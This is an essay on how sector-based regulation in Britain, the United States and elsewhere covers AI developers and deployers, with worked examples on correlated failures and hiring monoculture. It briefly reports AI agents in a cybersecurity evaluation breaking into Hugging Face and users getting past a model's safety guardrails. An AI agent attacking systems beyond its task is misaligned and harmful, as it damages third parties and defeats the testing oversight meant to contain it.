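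The other two regulators get involved only if the assistant does particular things. If it recommends store credit or insurance, the retailer might need FCA authorisation and might have to follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers services that search more than one website or database. If the assistant compares prices on other shops' websites, it might count as a search service, and the retailer would then have to assess the risk that customers will come across fraud or content harmful to children.

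The retailer could therefore move the assistant in or out of a regulator's remit by changing a feature. In the DRCF's example, the assistant at first uses only the retailer's own catalogue, and Ofcom takes an interest only when the assistant starts to look beyond it. Even then, the DRCF warns, whether the Act applies depends on the facts of the case.

The law firm Ashurst's *DRCF* describes practical problems with this overlap. In its example, a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming platform could concern all four regulators at once. They would have to decide who enforces first, and they might expect different things of the same firm. Regulators' rules can also change while their remits stay the same. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a change to British data protection law in February 2026 replaced a near-ban on fully automated decisions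 with more permissive safeguards. The ICO's jurisdiction over the assistant is unchanged, but the retailer has more freedom.

The four regulators in the DRCF still leave some matters uncovered. Their paper omits broader social and environmental concerns because these fall outside their remits. Coverage of public services is also weak. Loosemore (2026) writes in *Latest Agentic Score* that the regulators understandably concentrate on consumers, while no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. The same agent might handle both a shopping return and a benefits claim.

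### Where the model's developer stands

The retailer in the example probably did not build the model behind its assistant. If it rented the model from an AI laboratory, the four remits would apply to the two companies roughly as follows.

| Regulator | What its law describes | Retailer (deployer) | Laboratory (developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Handling of personal data | Covered | Covered when it handles personal data itself, for example in training |
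| CMA | Competition, and businesses' treatment of consumers | Covered | Covered by competition law, and by consumer law when it sells to the public |
| FCA | Listed financial activities | Covered if the assistant arranges insurance or credit | Usually not covered as a supplier |
| Ofcom | Communications and certain online services | Covered if the assistant counts as a search service | Usually not covered as a supplier |

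An AI laboratory is subject to the horizontal rules, which the ICO and the CMA enforce across sectors. Sector laws mostly cover the provision of services to customers or patients. When a laboratory rents its model to a bank or a hospital, the bank lends the money and the hospital treats the patients, so they answer to the financial and health regulators and the laboratory does not.

Product laws also often fail to cover the developer of the underlying model, because many of them apply according to a product's intended purpose. A software firm that sells a tool for diagnosing skin cancer has stated a medical purpose. The laboratory that developed the model inside the tool also sells it to law firms and game studios. It can truthfully call the model general-purpose, which keeps it outside the legal definition of a medical device maker.

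This matters more because deployers do not control everything that could go wrong. The developer trains the model, decides how to test it and issues the updates. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is split among the model's provider, the firm that builds a system around it and the firm that uses the system. Companies and other groups that responded to the DRCF's call for views asked regulators to consider the duties of model developers, including over fraud. If an update made the hospital assistant from the earlier example omit allergies, a health regulator might be able to stop hospitals from using it, but would probably have no power to make the developer correct the model.

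Sector law can apply to a developer who builds for one sector. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself. The manufacturer or software developer answers for such offences instead, as the think tank interface explains. Parliament could do this because the developer of driving software knows the software will be used for driving. To pass a similar law for a general-purpose model, Parliament would have to decide which of the model's thousands of uses the developer should answer for, including uses the developer has never heard of.

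### People who seek redress

In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the law firm AWO published an analysis of how UK law would treat people harmed by AI assistants. They worked through four imagined cases:

- A wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse.
- A personal assistant buys and invests in ways that lose its user money.
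- An assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice about a housing or benefits claim.
- An AI companion gradually moves its user towards intolerant political views.

Smakman, who works at the institute, reports that the team struggled to find an effective route to redress in any of them.

Two of Smakman's reasons come from how the law divides its subject. With no law specifically about AI, people must rely on a mixture of general and sector laws, and the stronger sector rules apply only when an assistant meets a threshold, such as having a medical purpose. Merging all the regulators into one would probably not remove the other reasons. People have difficulty getting evidence, because data protection law entitles them to general information about how a company uses their data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in their case. The standard of care that a developer must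 meet is unclear. Users who trust an assistant may not notice its mistakes, and may weaken a later claim by failing to limit the damage. The law also has no obvious category for harms such as a slow change in someone's political opinions.

The cases are invented, so they show where a claim would be hard to win, not how often people suffer such harm. AWO had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes one of AWO's solicitors on the need for realistic ways for people to enforce their rights. AWO did both analyses, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it does suggest that two years of the sector-based approach had not removed the problem.

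The protection that comes with legal advice can depend on who provides it. Anyone in England and Wales may give most kinds of legal advice, but solicitors answer to a regulator. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* notes that solicitors' clients are protected by professional oversight and an established complaints process, while people who use an AI legal tool directly may have neither. In the board's survey of 1,000 adults, redress for harm was one of five protections that people were not prepared to give up.

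### How far general law reaches

The four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) agree that their existing rules apply to AI agents. In remarks reported in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority said that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do.

A Canadian case from 2024 supports this view. Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay compensation. It did not need a law about AI or a ruling on the chatbot's developer to do so.

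Negligence law can also help people who have no contract with the company that harmed them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a statement on the subject. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that in many cases the usual requirements (a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm) will be easy to apply. That is more optimistic than the Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis, mostly because the two start from different cases. Someone left more isolated by an AI companion would have no false statement or sum of money to point to, as Moffatt did.

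General regulators can sometimes act against a developer directly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about a month later, with an age check and clearer privacy information. This was far quicker than the American agencies had been with the grass or the health apps. However, the authority's powers concerned personal data, so it could not use them to set a standard for ChatGPT's medical or financial advice.

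Sector regulators can influence developers indirectly, through the firms they supervise. A financial regulator can expect a bank to test a supplier's model, keep records of its decisions and have a plan for replacing it, and the bank can write these requirements into its contract. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses its expectations to technology providers and social media platforms as well as to financial firms. An expectation is weaker than a legal power, but a company that wants banks as customers has a reason to meet it. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten financial stability, and the financial regulators then directly oversee its services to the sector. That law was written for large failures and would not help a customer who received one bad recommendation.

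A regulator that relies on the firms it regulates for information about an AI developer depends on their bargaining power. In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance that its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials. Mills (2026) expects financial firms to become dependent on suppliers with market power over their core operations. A large bank might persuade a laboratory to share its test results, but a small insurance broker would probably have to accept the standard terms, as would most retailers and medical practices. If firms cannot get information from a developer, their regulator cannot get it either, unless it has its own power to demand it.

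When people ask a general-purpose chatbot for financial advice, no regulated firm is involved. In the FCA's consumer research, around 26 per cent of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Only 9 per cent use traditional financial advice. Mills judged the overall framework sound but warned that general-purpose tools could influence financial decisions without clear oversight, because the FCA's remit depends on listed activities. His first recommendation was to "secure and adapt" the boundary of that remit, and the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the FCA to review it. For now, a saver who receives bad advice from a model could use the financial complaints system only if the advice came through a regulated adviser.

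## What current proposals leave to sector regulators

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, who can otherwise fall outside every sector regulator's remit. The United States, Britain, India, Australia and Japan have so far relied mainly on existing regulators and laws.

### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework*, which sets out recommendations for a federal AI law. The framework advises that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing regulators would oversee AI in the sectors they know, and industry would lead the writing of standards. Congress would also set up regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which firms can try out products under relaxed rules.

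The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome. States could still enforce general laws, such as fraud laws, against AI developers and users. They could also decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House regards as inherently interstate and a matter of foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model.

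Only the federal government could then make rules specifically about how laboratories develop models, and the White House does not propose giving any regulator that job. Its closest proposal is to ask Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, the most capable ones, and plan for any security concerns.

Suppose again that an update makes a hospital's AI assistant leave allergies out of patients' notes. The FDA could act if the assistant counted as a medical device. A state could sue if the software firm had misled hospitals, and an injured patient could presumably still sue under ordinary liability law. But no state could pass a law requiring the laboratory to test its updates, and no federal agency would be instructed to require such tests.

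The White House's recommendations are less sector-based than the sentence about a new rulemaking body suggests. The White House wants AI services that minors are likely to use to check users' ages and reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It also wants more enforcement against AI impersonation scams, and suggests that Congress consider protecting people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or face. All of these measures would apply across sectors, but they deal with harms that legislators already recognise. The document contains no general duty to test models or report incidents. Such a duty might reveal harms nobody has thought of yet.

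For workers, the White House recommends adding AI to existing training programmes by "non-regulatory methods" and studying how AI changes the tasks in people's jobs. It proposes no rules on using AI to hire, monitor or dismiss workers.

### The argument over existing regulators

A new AI agency would need people who understand drug trials, credit scoring and railway signals, and would probably have to hire them from existing regulators. Some of those regulators have considerable experience with AI. By 2025 the FDA had publicly listed more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices.

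Supporters of the sector-based approach also argue that whether a model causes harm usually depends on how people use it. One model might draft both a wedding speech and a hospital discharge summary, and only a mistake in the summary is likely to injure anyone. A single standard for the model would be too strict for speeches or too lax for hospitals. The White House reasons similarly when it says states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

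A separate AI agency could also duplicate the work of sector regulators. An American bank that refuses someone a loan must already give reasons and must not discriminate, whether or not it used AI. If the bank also answered to an AI agency, it might have to document the same system twice to meet different expectations.

This reasoning works well for discharge summaries and loans, but badly for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported the following month that about 700 agents had taken part. The harm occurred while OpenAI was testing its own system, so there was no use in a sector for a regulator to oversee. Laws against computer intrusion apply in every sector, but legislators wrote them with human intruders in mind.

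Another objection is that U.S. sector regulators could end up as short of money and AI staff as Britain's. The White House asks Congress to ensure technical capacity in the national security agencies, but not in the health, financial or transport regulators that would do most of the regulating. Industry-led standards may help a regulator with few specialists, but developers can ignore them unless a law, contract or court makes them binding.

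Supporters can reply that Congress could write new rules without creating a new rulemaking body, for example by giving an existing agency powers over developers and leaving hospitals to the FDA. This would comply with the wording of the White House's advice, though perhaps not with its preference for light regulation. People on both sides sometimes treat "no new agency" and "no new rules for developers" as the same position, but sector expertise is a much weaker argument for the second, because knowing how to judge a drug trial does not help anyone judge whether a laboratory has properly isolated the AI agents it is testing.

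### What Congress has done

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the kind of national AI standard the White House wanted, but members had written several proposals that would put duties on developers.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have put existing federal AI programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

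The draft AI legislation focused on developers of powerful models and left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). This division could fit a sector-based system quite well, since hospitals and banks would continue to answer to their own regulators while federal rules covered the developers. The text published as Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* also defines AI by what a system does, such as learning from experience, rather than by the purpose for which it is sold, so a developer could not escape the definition by calling its model general-purpose.

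Three weeks later, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Obernolte to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center is a non-regulatory part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models under agreements with their developers.

Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements for frontier developers vary with company size and include publishing model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and limits), managing catastrophic risks, undergoing independent audits and reporting serious incidents. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill concentrated on a "handful of companies".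 The bill would create uniform national standards, one of the White House's aims, but its duties on developers go well beyond the March recommendations.

After the attack on Hugging Face, some senators wanted to go further. In September negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 16 September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act. The delay in Congress was evidently not due to a lack of proposals, since committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to the members' letter, quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

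The following month, House Democrats presented a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of American AI rules to survive the change in control, but says the change could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

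A separate, continuing dispute concerns whether federal law should override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override them since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase them. Congress, however, can override them by statute. If it did so along the lines of the March recommendations but did not pass something like the FRONTIER Act, laboratories would face fewer specific rules than they do now.

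### Powers that officials used in 2026

While Congress debated, officials responded to risks from particular models with the powers they already had.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for assessing the national security risks of advanced models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners as well as before its public release. A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also ruled out mandatory licensing.

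Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells a particular firm that it needs a licence for particular exports, and the department can send one without first writing a public rule. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and followed researchers' discovery that users could bypass the models' safety guardrails. It calls this the first direct use of American export controls on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, despite the wording of the executive order.

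Export controls worked quickly but were an odd fit for the problem. Congress designed them to control which foreign buyers get sensitive goods and technology, but a weak guardrail is dangerous wherever the user lives. Other developers also learn little from a letter to one company about what the government expects of them. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

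In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Unlike most financial or health regulators, the FTC could demand this information directly from the developers. To win a case, it would still have to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive, which may be difficult if a dangerous model harmed no consumers and its maker had promised nothing.

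On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court could clarify how much care a developer must take when testing its agents, but that may take years. The White House's March recommendations would probably allow the case if it rests on general state law, because they preserve such laws even against developers.

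The fourth response involved no legal power. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

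The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The audits have no completion deadline.

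Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, asks who will check the auditors and calls this a giant loophole in the accord (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, since a company that chooses its own auditor has some reason to choose a lenient one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, through whose cloud services many businesses rent AI models, did not.

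| Response in 2026 | Who acted | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Anthropic's models, June | Commerce Department | Export controls | Designed for foreign transfers, not safety in general |
| Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection law | Must show unfair or deceptive conduct |
| Lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, November | California | Action in court | Slow, and comes after the harm |
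| Accord on safety teams and audits, September | White House and six companies | Voluntary promises | No legal penalty for breaking them |

None of the four responses came from a sector regulator. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and none of the other officials Stan lists at its December meeting runs a health, transport or financial regulator. This is partly because bodies with economy-wide powers will naturally lead most actions against model developers, while sector regulators deal with the hospitals and banks that use the models. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a bank, banking regulators would have examined the bank's defences.

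The American government noticed these risks but had to act with whatever powers it had, and each covered only part of the problem. The Commerce Department could restrict a model's export but had no general authority to set safety standards for it, and the FTC could examine what Anthropic had told consumers. Two of the four responses came months after an incident they addressed, and in all four, no agency applied a safety rule that a developer could have read beforehand.

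### New York's AI office in a financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they manage safety and to report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Unusually, the law creates the office that will oversee them inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

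The act gives the office a remit over developers whatever sectors their customers belong to, so its location in the department does not restrict it to finance. The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, so its staff have experience handling reports that companies are reluctant to make. California's 2025 frontier AI law sends the corresponding reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has more experience with disasters than with supervising companies.

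A state can give a sector regulator, such as its banking department, a cross-sector AI job without building a new agency. AI may then compete with the department's main work for staff and attention, especially during a banking crisis. The department will also need a way to pass what it learns to health and transport officials.

The RAISE Act concentrates on catastrophic risks, as does the California law on which New York modelled its final version. An AI assistant that omitted patients' allergies at hundreds of hospitals might injure many people, one at a time, without any case qualifying as a reportable incident. The developer's published safety plan might not cover the problem either. New York has created a cross-sector regulator for the largest dangers and left the rest to sector regulators and general law.

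The act is also the kind of state law that the White House wants Congress to override, because it regulates AI development. Congress could therefore override New York's solution without replacing it.

### Britain's principles and the dispute over a bill

The five principles that British regulators apply to AI come from a white paper of March 2023. They cover safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, and ways to contest decisions and get redress. The reasoning behind them resembled the American argument about use. The white paper explained that a chatbot handling complaints for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

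The government recognised in its white paper that regulators might overlook some risks, and planned a small central team to look for gaps. It also expected to place a legal duty on regulators, after a trial period, to have due regard to the white paper's principles, but no such duty followed. The duty would have required each regulator to consider fairness or safety within its existing remit, without extending any regulator's remit to a laboratory that sells a model to every sector.

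The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek appropriate legislation, but Britain still has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has more technical expertise than most regulators, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model.

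In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. In a speech on 30 November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

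The government has a practical case for seeking agreement abroad first. Most of the leading developers are American, and one might delay a British release or skip the country to avoid a rule that applied nowhere else. But Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 suggests that a developer may change its product for one country if a regulator there has the legal power to insist. An international compact would not give British regulators that power. Parliament would still need to legislate, so the compact looks like a reason to delay a bill rather than abandon it.

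A bill aimed only at frontier developers would also leave some gaps in British law open. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's hypothetical cases, victims had trouble getting evidence of what an AI assistant had done, and licensing laboratories would not help them get it. A law about catastrophic risk would probably also leave out hiring, monitoring and dismissal, which the Trades Union Congress covered in its 2024 draft AI bill.

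### India, Australia and Japan

India's information technology ministry published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights can deal with many of the risks. Sector regulators would continue to enforce the rules in their own fields. The guidelines recommend clarifying how the country's main information technology statute, written in 2000, classifies AI developers and deployers. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents, which could collect reports that no single regulator would see.

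Australia came closer to regulating general-purpose models. In September 2024 the government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and its proposals covered advanced general-purpose models because nobody could foresee all their uses. The *National AI Plan* of December 2025 dropped that approach in favour of existing laws. Regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own areas, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute.

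Japan's 2025 AI law created a headquarters chaired by the prime minister and made up of all the ministers. The law requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI measures, but it has no fines. The government can study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. Separate business guidelines from 2024 give different advice to AI developers, firms that provide AI services and firms that use them, but officials cannot compel any of them to follow it.

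### Who covers what

In all five countries, deployers have the clearest supervision, since an AI system in a bank or hospital usually comes under the rules that already apply there. Supervision of developers depends much more on voluntary promises and general law. Workers mostly have to rely on employment and discrimination laws that apply whether or not an employer uses AI, though a few places have added rules specific to AI. Illinois, for instance, has banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring since January 2026.

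| Country | Developers of general-purpose models | Deployers | Incidents that cross sectors | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | General federal and state law, the voluntary Accord, and frontier laws in California and (from 2027) New York | Sector regulators, the FTC and states | No national reporting duty; the two state laws cover serious incidents at frontier developers | Existing employment law and some state AI laws |
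| Britain | Data protection, competition and consumer law; voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Sector regulators applying the five principles, and general regulators | No single responsible body; four regulators coordinate on digital services | Employment, equality, data protection and safety law |
| India | General law, with unclear duties under the information technology statute | Sector regulators and general law | National database recommended | Existing labour law |
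| Australia | General law; the AI Safety Institute advises but does not regulate | Existing regulators, each in its own area | No general reporting duty; the AI Safety Institute monitors risks | Existing workplace and safety law |
| Japan | Duty to cooperate with government measures, without fines | The same duty, plus sector laws | Government may study cases and issue guidance | Existing labour law |

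## How risks that cross sectors look small inside each one

Hospital and bank regulators each judge the risks of AI within their own sector. A regulator can estimate those risks correctly and still not know that other sectors have the same problem, or that it all comes from one company.

### One supplier behind ten failures

Suppose that ten sectors, among them hospitals, banks and railways, each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. Each sector's regulator enters 2 per cent in its risk register. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten sectors fail in the same year is 0.02 to the tenth power, or about one in 100 quadrillion.

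Now suppose that all ten sectors rent AI from the same supplier, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a breakdown that would stop all of them. Separate causes within each sector add about another 1 per cent. Each sector's register still correctly shows a 2 per cent risk, but the chance that all ten fail together is now about 1 per cent.

| | Unrelated causes | Half the risk from one supplier |
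|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given sector fails in a year | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of sector failures a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 18% | 11% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1% |

With a shared supplier, failures are just as frequent on average, but many of them happen at the same time, so fewer years contain any. The supplier has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a breakdown, so a regulator who checked a decade of records would probably find no sign of the danger.

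A real breakdown might not stop every sector, because some could fall back on paper records or human staff. Suppose instead that the supplier breaks down in 2 per cent of years and each sector then has an even chance of coping. Each sector's total risk of failure in a year would still be about 2 per cent. All ten would almost never fail together, but at least five would in a little over 1 per cent of years. If the failures had unrelated causes, the chance of five or more in a year would be less than one in a million.

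Something similar happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

To find a risk that crosses sectors, regulators need to know which suppliers other sectors also depend on. They cannot find it by improving their own estimates, because those are already right. Ten failures at once are also worse than ten in different years, because sectors rely on one another to recover. A hospital that has lost its records system can still order supplies if the banks and railways are working.

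### Incidents below the threshold

Regulators often require reports or open investigations only above a certain threshold, so that their staff don't spend their time on trivial cases. Suppose regulators in twelve sectors would each investigate a type of AI error after 100 reports in a year, but each receives only 40. None of them investigates, although there are 480 reports in total. If one regulator had received all 480, as might happen with a faulty medical device, it would have investigated.

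The threshold also delays discovery while a problem is growing. If incidents double every year and are spread evenly across the twelve sectors, someone counting all of them would reach 100 when each sector had only eight or nine. A regulator counting one sector would reach 100 more than three and a half years later.

Real thresholds more often depend on the size of an organisation or the severity of an incident. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Britain's main cybersecurity rules for essential services cover an energy company only if it exceeds a size threshold for the service it provides or a regulator has designated it. A fault in software used by a hundred small energy suppliers might affect as many customers as a fault at one large supplier, yet involve no company that the rules cover. In 2026 the government and the energy regulator proposed baseline requirements for every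 licensed company in downstream gas and electricity.

Financial firms in the European Union must report "major" IT incidents, and the EU's supervisory authorities had published their first report on these incidents by the end of June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). An AI model that gave slightly wrong answers at several hundred firms could cause considerable harm in total without causing a major incident at any of them.

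Lower reporting thresholds would bring in more reports than staff could read, most of them about unrelated mistakes. Combining reports across sectors also works only if the sectors describe incidents in compatible ways. Somebody would have to recognise that an allergy missing from a hospital note and an exclusion missing from an insurance summary might come from the same fault in the same model.

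### When employers use similar models

Hiring happens in every sector, but sector regulators mostly do not supervise it. A bank, a hospital and a supermarket might all screen applicants with the same AI, and each would see only its own rejections. Researchers call this reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy.

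In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse even when it works normally and is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking.

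In this invented example, one candidate is outstanding and the many others are equally ordinary. A firm's own staff rank the outstanding candidate first 50 per cent of the time. The algorithm does so 65 per cent of the time, and ranks the candidate second another 5 per cent of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is then as follows.

| | The other firm uses its own staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
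|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own staff | 37.5% | 33.75% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 48.75% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35 per cent chance of hiring the best candidate, compared with 37.5 per cent if both had relied on their own staff. When one firm overlooks the best candidate, a second firm using its own staff has a fresh chance of noticing that person, while a second firm using the same ranking can only take the next name on a list that put the wrong candidate first.

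Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. A much better algorithm would not have it. In the example, two firms working independently find the best candidate 75 per cent of the time, so an algorithm that put that candidate first 80 per cent of the time would beat them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market, though it leaves other models for later work.

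Applicants may care less about the average quality of hiring than about whether everyone will turn them down. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines a systemic failure as a case in which every decision-maker fails the same person. It divides the observed rate of these failures by the rate expected if the decisions were independent. If three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, an eighth of applicants will get three rejections. If a quarter do, the ratio is 2, and rejections are concentrated on the same people more than chance would predict.

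Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. They were surprised that systems built on the same general-purpose model did not always have them. The result depended on how developers adapted the model. Retraining the whole model for a task produced more varied outcomes than adding a small final layer and leaving the rest unchanged. A list of which firms rent which model is therefore a good start for regulators, but it cannot show by itself how alike the firms' decisions will be.

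### Different suppliers with the same errors

Later tests suggest that using different suppliers may not make decisions independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

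Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random from a set of 20, around 20 per cent got none. Some of this exclusion is reasonable, since all the employers were filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it.

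*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, September 2026) reported a similar test of ten models from ten companies. It compared each model's base version, trained only to predict text, with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. All ten base versions rejected the same 5.6 per cent of applicants, compared with 17.3 per cent for the further-trained versions. The latter rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent between groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because the further-trained versions were 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants.

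The extra training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to jobs, and Bone and colleagues think this explains much of the growing agreement. An employer might therefore test one model, find that it chooses well, and reasonably adopt it. Only someone comparing all ten models would discover that nearly a fifth of the applicants had no chance with any of them. The models were fairly small and run on a single processor, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

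The same pattern may extend beyond hiring. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are unreliable.

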